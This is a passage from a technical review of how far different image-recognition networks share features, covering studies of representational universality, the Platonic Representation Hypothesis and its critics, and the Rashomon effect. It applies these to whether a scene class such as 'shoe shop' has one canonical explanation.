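Online raters viewed the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. The raters found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable ("neither"), compared with 4% of the most universal. They saw a shared object or idea, with or without a shared appearance, in 80% of the most universal dimensions.

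The object labels also suggest that networks agree best on what kind of object a photograph shows. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation in values was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was among photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour, texture or viewpoint.

Some of the least universal dimensions may be artefacts of the factorisation. A dimension that changes from run to run in one network can't recur reliably in others, and it may also look meaningless to raters. Such dimensions would exaggerate the link between universality and interpretability.

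Rare dimensions account for about as much of a network's similarity table as widely shared ones do. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the table. The correlation between this loss and the dimension's universality was 0.01 over all dimensions, and the median correlation within individual networks was 0.08. Describing a network only by its shared dimensions would therefore leave out a great deal.

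Networks with higher average universality scores better predicted the activity of cells in a visual area of the macaque brain (*r* = 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (*r* = 0.76). The more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of the human choices and the less universal half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Architecture and training task

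Mahner and colleagues found no reliable effect of architecture on average universality among 64 networks trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs (F(3, 60) = 2.54, p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). They compared 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and 3 hybrids.

This result leaves open the possibility that architecture has an effect. The correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, apparently five here, so the uncorrected value was about 0.07. Architecture explained an estimated 7% of the variation between networks, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 29%.

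Training task had a much clearer effect. Mahner and colleagues compared 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, and the type of task explained an estimated 60% of the variation (F(3, 19) = 12.7, p < 0.001). Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least universal. Scene classifiers all have the same kind of task, so task type should matter little in comparisons between them.

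Convolutional networks and transformers could have the same average universality and still have different dimensions. Suppose a survey covers three of each, and every network has two dimensions. One is "food" in all six networks, and the other is "round" in the convolutional networks and "outdoors" in the transformers. "Food" matches in all five other networks and scores 1, while "round" and "outdoors" each match in two of the five and score 0.4. Every network averages 0.7, so the test would find no difference, even though half of each network's dimensions are specific to its architecture.

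A dimension can score highly without being shared across architectures. Of the 162 networks, 99 are convolutional, so a dimension that all of them shared perfectly and no other network had would score 98/161, or 0.61, which is above the highest score in the survey. A dimension shared in the same way by only the 51 transformers would score 50/161, or 0.31. If architecture-specific dimensions were common, transformers would therefore tend to have lower average scores than convolutional networks. The lack of a clear gap is some evidence that such dimensions are not common, although closer agreement among transformers than among convolutional networks could also explain it.

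It would be better to compute the scores separately for pairs with the same architecture and pairs with different architectures. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 networks, so anyone could do this without running the networks again. The two sets of scores may differ, since the important image regions in Jiang and colleagues' cross-testing formed rough clusters by architecture.

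### Matching single units

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) provides more direct evidence that convolutional networks and transformers can share particular features. It looks for single units that respond to the same things in several networks, using an image generator as the link between them:

1. Generate 1,600 images and pass them through a network that takes images as input.
2. Correlate the activation map of every unit in that network with the map of every unit in the generator, over all images and positions. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
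3. Repeat this with other networks, and keep the generator units that have a partner in all of them.

This typically leaves about 50 concepts after similar units are grouped. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish, the search covered three ResNet-50s and two transformers, all trained in different ways. The shared units responded to the fish and to the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, as well as to contours, shading and skin tone. So both architectures can have units that respond to an object's context. This fits the earlier suggestion that ViT-S may represent the hands in the "barbell" photographs.

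The search can't show how much the networks share overall, because it misses concepts that the generator lacks and concepts that a network spreads over several units. It also doesn't test whether a network uses the shared units to choose a class.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, investigated how the number of matching units changes as networks grow. They compared image generators with vision transformers of up to 5 billion weights, and also ran a separate analysis of language models. The number of matches followed

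number of matches = *c* · *x*^α,

where *x* is the average number of units in the two networks, *c* is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many units, there are therefore only 3 to 5 times as many matches, and the matching share of all units falls by half or more. Untrained networks had very few matches, and their number showed no consistent trend with size, so the growth isn't just a result of having more units to choose from.

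Dravid and colleagues explain the falling proportion of matching units by competition among features for units. A very useful feature gets a unit that represents little else, which makes it easy to match. Less useful features share units in combinations that vary between networks. If this is right, two large networks could represent many of the same features even though most of their units don't match. The vision analysis included only transformers, so it doesn't show whether architecture affects the number of matches.

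### Do better networks become more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes, including networks trained only on images or only on text, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

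"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models by which scene photographs from Places365 they represent as most alike. For each photograph, the paper finds the *k* nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculates the fraction that appear in both sets. If each model has ten neighbours for a photograph of a shoe shop and six are in both sets, the overlap is 0.6. Models that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had more neighbours in common with one another than weak models did.

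Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so models trained on more tasks are more likely to have similar representations. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and so to arrive at the same one.

Mahner and colleagues found no such trend in their survey. Average universality was unrelated to accuracy on ImageNet (ρ = −0.04) or to the number of weights (*r* = 0.08). The two studies used different measures of both performance and similarity, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the trend may depend on the choice of measure.

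For scene classes, the main limitation of neighbour overlap is that it doesn't show why two photographs are neighbours. One network might place shoe shops close together because they contain shoes, and another because they contain rows of shelves. Both networks could have the same ten neighbours for every photograph of a shoe shop and still rely on different evidence.

### Criticism of the Platonic hypothesis

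Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare two networks' complete tables of similarities between images. With a fixed number of images, the CKA of two unrelated networks rises with the number of activations per image. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives more chances to find a high score.

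To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images in one network many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled analyses exceed, the corrected score is

max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0),

where *s* is the original score and the highest possible score is 1. An apparent similarity of 0.30 becomes 0.125 if τ is 0.20.

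Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45, whereas the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They regard this as a refinement of the original claim.

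Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the remaining agreement is local. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are the closest 1%, which is still a broad group. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. Among millions of images, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million images instead of 1,024, the overlap of ten neighbours between a vision and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

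Overlap remained much higher between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models, at 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. The criticisms therefore apply mainly to the claim that images and text lead to the same representation, and vision models still agree with one another a good deal.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, also found this contrast. On one set of captioned images, the best-matching layers of two vision models shared about 54% of their ten nearest neighbours, while the best layers of a vision and a language model shared only 14%. They defend part of the original trend because, when the captions were accurate and informative, stronger language models still agreed more with a vision model. However, agreement was never highest in the final layers, from which most methods in this report take a network's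 concepts.

Other critics object to inferring from the networks' agreement that they capture reality. *Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging, but argues that measures of the relations between items can't support the comparison with Plato. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible criteria for agreement by strength. The Platonic claim needs the strongest criterion, but neighbour overlap is one of the weakest.

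### From shared features to class scores

None of these surveys tests whether networks rely on their shared features to choose a class. Mahner and colleagues' similarity tables leave out the class weights, and features that vary little across the photographs hardly affect the tables. Such a feature could therefore affect a class score, if its class weight is large, without forming one of the 50 dimensions.

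Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the directions that change a network's output. They studied 19 vision transformers trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. For each class, they found the direction in an earlier layer that raises the class score most, averaged over many images. This extends the idea of a class weight vector to layers before the last. They also found, in a set of language models, the corresponding direction for each word.

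They then fitted a rotation to align the two sets of directions for some classes, and tested it on classes left out of the fitting. Adding a language model's rotated direction for a word to the classifier's activations multiplied the odds of the matching class by about 20. On the logarithmic scale they used, this was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and closely related classes shared two thirds of the increase. So the models partly share what drives a class score, mostly at the level of broad groups of classes.

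The results for DINOv2 and DINOv3 are good evidence that two models can share activations without sharing the directions that drive their outputs. Both models learned from unlabelled images, and a separate linear classifier then predicted classes from their activations. Their activations agreed with those of language models, but their output directions agreed less than those of a baseline with random layers (0.140 against 0.174). This result may not apply to ordinary scene classifiers, which learn their activations and class weights together. The study also didn't compare transformers with convolutional networks.

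### Scenes as an untested next step

Mahner and colleagues name complex scenes as an important next step. When they repeated their analysis with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in cluttered surroundings, the ranking of the networks by average universality stayed much the same (ρ = 0.81). This shows that the ranking is robust but not that the same dimensions recur, and the photographs were still of objects.

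Earlier work cited by Huh and colleagues gives some reason to expect similarities between object and scene networks. Researchers used a small learned connection to join the first layers of a network trained on ImageNet to the last layers of one trained on Places365, and the combined network still performed well. But early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, so the networks may be least similar in the later layers, where they form their evidence for a class.

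A scene survey could also be less useful than the object survey. The most universal dimensions in the object survey mostly separated kinds of object, such as footwear from fruit. The equivalent dimension for scenes might separate shoe shops from bakeries, and finding it in every network would show only that they all recognise shoe shops. To find out whether the networks use the same evidence, researchers would have to look at differences among photographs of shoe shops, such as whether price tags are visible. In the object survey, the dimensions that varied within a class were the least shared across networks.

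## Whether a scene class has one canonical visual explanation

Networks could share most of their features, and "shoe shop" could still lack a canonical explanation, because the phrase covers three different claims:

- People recognise the class by one set of concepts.
- All accurate networks rely on the same set of concepts.
- Each single network has one correct explanation.

Each of these can be true while another is false, as three invented situations show.

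| Situation | People share one set | Networks share one set | One explanation per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People go by shoes. Network A relies only on shoes, network B only on price tags. | yes | no | yes |
| Some people go by shoes, others by the benches for trying them on. Every network relies only on shoes. | no | yes | yes |
| People go by shoes. All the networks are copies of one network that has two exact explanations. | yes | yes | no |

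For the last situation, suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "shoe", (0, 1) for "shelf" and (0.71, 0.71) for "shoe display", and the class weight vector is (1, 1). The weight vector equals "shoe" plus "shelf", and it also equals 1.41 times "shoe display". The copies share a strategy because they compute the same thing, but the weights fit both descriptions of that strategy equally well.

### What people go by

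After their experiment with single cut-out objects, Wiesmann and Võ ran a second one to find which properties make an object a good clue to the scene class. Participants saw each object for only 50 milliseconds and still chose the right class 52.6% of the time. They then rated the objects on ten properties. The best predictors of a correct answer were specificity (the object occurs only in that class) and frequency (most scenes of that class contain it). A stove is both specific to kitchens and frequent in them. Books are frequent in living rooms but also appear in other scenes, and a rice cooker is specific to kitchens, though many kitchens don't have one.

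Even obvious clues are often missing from some scenes of a class or present in other classes. *Statistics of high-level scene context* reports object counts for 3,499 photographs from 16 scene classes. Sofas appeared in 86% of living rooms, and a scene with a sofa had a 0.78 probability of being a living room. Someone who relied on sofas alone would miss about one living room in seven and mislabel some other rooms as living rooms.

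People can also use evidence other than objects. Wiesmann and Võ point out that deserts contain few objects, so people may recognise them by their layout. There is plenty of such information in photographs. A simple classifier in *Statistics of high-level scene context* received only the number, sizes and positions of the objects, without their names, and still labelled 61% of the photographs correctly. (This doesn't show that people use the same information.)

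People also differ in what they consider a typical scene. In *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes*, participants drew typical versions of scenes such as a kitchen, bathroom and café, and the researchers turned the drawings into standardised 3D pictures. Participants categorised pictures based on their own drawings more accurately than those based on other people's. *Characterizing internal models of the visual environment* adds that experiments in this field often depend on the researcher's idea of which properties matter, so a list of diagnostic objects can omit clues that nobody thought to test.

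People seem to share many good clues for recognising a scene class, but not a fixed set that defines it. For example, a shop that sells shoes is a shoe shop even if it keeps all of them in boxes.

Even a perfect list of the clues people use wouldn't tell us what networks use. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, "wall" contributed 24.8% of a network's score for a living room photograph, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%. Yet walls were the only objects that *Statistics of high-level scene context* found in all 16 scene classes, which makes them a very poor clue by human standards. But the network may not be so different from people. If "wall" raises the scores for bedrooms and offices just as much, it helps the network rule out beaches but not choose between rooms.

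### The argument against a shared strategy

The claim that all accurate networks rely on one set of concepts is the one that comparisons between networks can test most directly. The argument against it has three premises:

1. Some equally accurate networks have explanations that name different concepts.
2. The difference is in the networks, not in the measurement.
3. Accuracy doesn't favour one set of concepts over the others.

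Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that accurate networks don't all rely on one set of concepts. Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that the very best networks would still agree.

### Equally good models and the shared core

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, used the term "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He took the name from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. In his simplest example, a regression may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of them fit within 1% of the best. Of the three equations he gives as an illustration, two share one variable and the third shares none with either. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32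 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that researchers therefore can't determine which model generated the data.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then computes the class from those predictions alone. Feng and colleagues trained ten such models together, with a penalty on similar concept predictions, and counted only models within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's accuracy. On animal photographs, the top ten concepts from each model included 59 different concepts in total. For "beaver", one model gave weight to chewing teeth and small size, while another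 gave the most weight to "hands", which beavers don't have.

These models differ because Feng and colleagues trained them to differ. One objection to premise 1 is therefore that good networks may otherwise share a core, and that this core may be the canonical explanation. When Feng and colleagues trained ten models in the ordinary way, with different seeds, the concept predictions were much more alike, with an average cosine between models of 0.80 for two similar birds and 0.85 for bobcats and leopards. All four scene networks in the shoe shop comparison also had "shoe" in common.

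*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) gives this idea some indirect support. It takes photographs, mostly of objects, and compares the 50 images most similar to each one according to three vision models. Classifiers built on all three models were correct for 68.3% of the photographs where these sets overlapped by at least 40%, and for 24.1% where they overlapped by less than 10%. The models may therefore agree on typical examples and differ on odd ones, although the odd ones may simply be harder to classify.

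But a core can be very small. Even the top-ten lists of Feng and colleagues' ordinarily trained models contained 43 different concepts between them for the animal photographs, where identical lists would have contained 10. A core can also disappear as more networks are compared. If one network relies on shoes and price tags, another on shoes and shelves, and a third on price tags and shelves, every pair shares a concept but all three share none.

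Whether a core amounts to a shared strategy depends on how well networks can recognise the scene from it alone. If every network still recognised a shoe shop when only the shoes were visible, and failed when the shoes were hidden, it would be fair to call shoes the common strategy. In the early deletion experiment on one scene network, beds were nearly indispensable for recognising bedrooms. The objection therefore does not refute premise 1 but limits what follows from it, since networks can differ in their full sets of concepts and still share an important one.

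### Different names for the same evidence

Breiman's regressions also show a possible problem with premise 2. If variables 3 and 5 are nearly copies of each other, an equation with one of them makes almost the same predictions as an equation with the other, so the two equations describe nearly the same relationship using different variables. Explanations of networks have the same weakness, because "boot" can replace "shoe" in the explanation even when two networks are almost identical.

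Many studies of the Rashomon effect are open to this objection. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 decision-tree models to predict a car's next action from a list of the distances, positions and movements of nearby objects. The models' performance differed by at most 2%, but which features mattered varied considerably between them. Spieker and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem, but some of it may come from related features, such as distance and relative position, that can stand in for each other.

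Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate three questions: how many good models exist, how often they give different labels, and whether they use different evidence for the same label. They trained pools of 100 models, including small ResNets for image classification, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Having more good models did not necessarily mean more disagreement over labels or evidence, so finding many good networks only weakly suggests that they use many strategies. They used heatmaps and similar attribution methods to compare the evidence, and they warn that these methods don't reveal a model's causal mechanism.

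D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by testing behaviour instead of comparing explanations. They trained 50 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
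| heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy differed over 20 times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that the training procedure can return any of many networks with equally good test results. Networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images can therefore differ in more than the names that an explanation method gives to their evidence. If only the names had differed, the copies would have coped equally well with pixelation.

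This is weaker evidence that they rely on different concepts. Two networks may both rely on shoes, but one may have a shoe detector that works better on coarse pixels. The ObjectNet results also show that the copies have much in common. Pairs of copies disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. They agreed on the other 49.1%, but only about 26% of their labels were correct, so they must have made the same mistake on at least 23% of the photographs. With so many possible labels, this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

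Concept bottleneck models come closer to showing that classifiers themselves differ in the concepts they use. Their class scores depend only on the predicted concepts, so if two models give "hands" different weights, the models themselves differ. But the part of a model that predicts "hands" could be responding to something else in the picture. A convincing test for scenes would remove the same objects from the same photographs and find that this makes some networks fail but not others.

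### Whether accuracy can pick a winner

Suppose that in every training photograph, shoes and price tags appear together in shoe shops and neither appears anywhere else. Let *s* be 1 if there are shoes and 0 if not, let *t* do the same for price tags, and let a network compute

score = α*s* + (1 − α)*t*,

where α is between 0 and 1. The network answers "shoe shop" if the score is above 0.5. Since *s* and *t* are always equal, the score is 1 for every shoe shop and 0 for everything else, whatever α is. There are infinitely many ways to weight the two concepts, all of them perfectly accurate, and the training photographs give no reason to prefer one.

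New photographs may give a reason, which is the main objection to premise 3. In a shoe shop without price tags, the score is α. A network with α = 0.9 gets this photograph right and one with α = 0.2 gets it wrong, so relying on shoes looks like the better strategy. Jiang and colleagues cite a dramatic example with real networks. When half of the image regions were missing, the transformer DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. (Some of that gap probably reflects how badly ResNets handle blanked-out regions.)

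However, which network does better depends on the new photographs. A closet full of shoes also has *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, but the network with α = 0.2 classifies it correctly and the one with α = 0.9 does not. D'Amour and colleagues found no sign that any of their 50 ResNets was best overall either. A network's performance on one kind of altered image barely predicted its performance on another, and every 95% confidence interval for these correlations included zero. With 50 networks, though, they could easily have missed modest correlations.

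No value of α would work on a test set with both closets and untagged shoe shops, because shoes without price tags would appear in both. A network would have to use something else, such as a counter, to tell them apart. Wider tests can therefore eliminate strategies and force networks to use more concepts. But if counters and cash registers always appear together in the wider test set, a network could use either, so accuracy can rule out many strategies and still leave more than one.

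### How many correct explanations one network has

A network can recognise the same photograph from any of several sets of patches, and researchers can often factorise its activations in several equally accurate ways. If an explanation is a list of concepts, one network can therefore have more than one correct explanation.

The effect of a specific change is much less ambiguous. Suppose researchers take 200 photographs of shoe shops, replace the shoes with empty shelves, and measure how much the average score for "shoe shop" falls. Anyone who repeats this with the same network and edited photographs will get the same number. Replacing the shoes with handbags might give a different number, but that would measure the effect of a different change.

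### Different strategies and mistaken ones

A network that relies on price tags where another relies on shoes isn't necessarily making a mistake. A strategy is mistaken if its cue stops indicating the class in the situations where people want to use the network. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions, which relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged to be cancerous, so it was an excellent clue in the training photographs, but it would be missing if the network had to assess a lesion before a doctor did.

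In the ink example, the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, so the most accurate networks will all tend to learn it. Agreement between these networks is then not evidence that their strategy is sound, because they could all be making the same mistake.

In other cases the training data fit more than one strategy, and only some copies learn a bad one. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for photographs from four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed clearly on a fifth type that was new to them. Testing the copies on the new camera would help to choose between them, though such a test would not help with the ink if every copy had learnt to depend on it.

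A concept list alone is a poor basis for calling a strategy mistaken. Feng and colleagues call "jungle" a spurious concept in one of their beaver models, which by their definition means that it is absent from the animal and has a negative weight. The absence of jungle therefore raises the score, and it is sensible evidence for a beaver. Similarly, the "airplane" in VGG16's crosswalk explanation may be a mislabelled detector for painted lines.

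It is safer to separate the suspected cue from the class. Suppose most training photographs of shoe shops come from one website and have its logo in the corner. Researchers could erase the logo from those photographs and paste it onto photographs of bookstores. If the network's labels follow the logo, its strategy will fail on photographs from elsewhere. The same test with price tags would be harder to interpret, because real shoe shops often have them. Relying on price tags is a more serious mistake the more shops without them the network will encounter.

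Equally accurate strategies can also differ in how evenly they perform across groups of people. Feng and colleagues trained ten models of similar accuracy to detect wavy hair in portraits, and compared how often each model detected it in younger and older people who had it. The gap in detection rates between the two groups ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Someone who cares about equal treatment has a good reason to choose the model with the smallest gap, even though the models are similarly accurate.

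### What to report instead of a single list

An explanation of a scene class should show how much each concept's importance varies between good networks. Spieker and colleagues mention model class reliance, an existing measure of how far a feature's importance varies within a class of models. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have used sets of near-optimal models to measure importance more robustly.

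For "shoe shop", such a report could look like this. The invented figures show how many percentage points of accuracy five equally accurate networks lose on this class when an editor removes certain objects from the photographs.

| Objects removed | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| shoes | 35 | 50 |
| price tags | 2 | 25 |
| counter | 0 | 3 |
| shoes and price tags | 58 | 62 |

All five networks rely heavily on shoes, but only some rely much on price tags, so a list of concepts from a single network might include or omit price tags depending on the seed. The losses are much more consistent across networks when shoes and price tags are removed together, which suggests that the networks divide the same total evidence differently between the two concepts.

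The range of concepts also depends on how researchers obtain the networks. Feng and colleagues' ordinarily trained models had 43 concepts in their top-ten lists for animals, while the models they trained to differ had 59. Ordinary retraining with new seeds shows what a typical network is likely to rely on, but training networks to differ is a better way to find out whether an accurate network has to rely on shoes.

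Named concepts will not account for all of the evidence behind a classification. In Zhou and colleagues' living room example, the residual supplied 40.2% of the score, about as much as "wall", "sofa" and "table" combined. A report should therefore state the residual along with the named concepts, the accuracy of each concept classifier and the probe dataset. It should also show how much each concept adds to the lead over the closest rival class, which would reveal whether "wall" helps the network to tell a living room from a bedroom or only from a beach.
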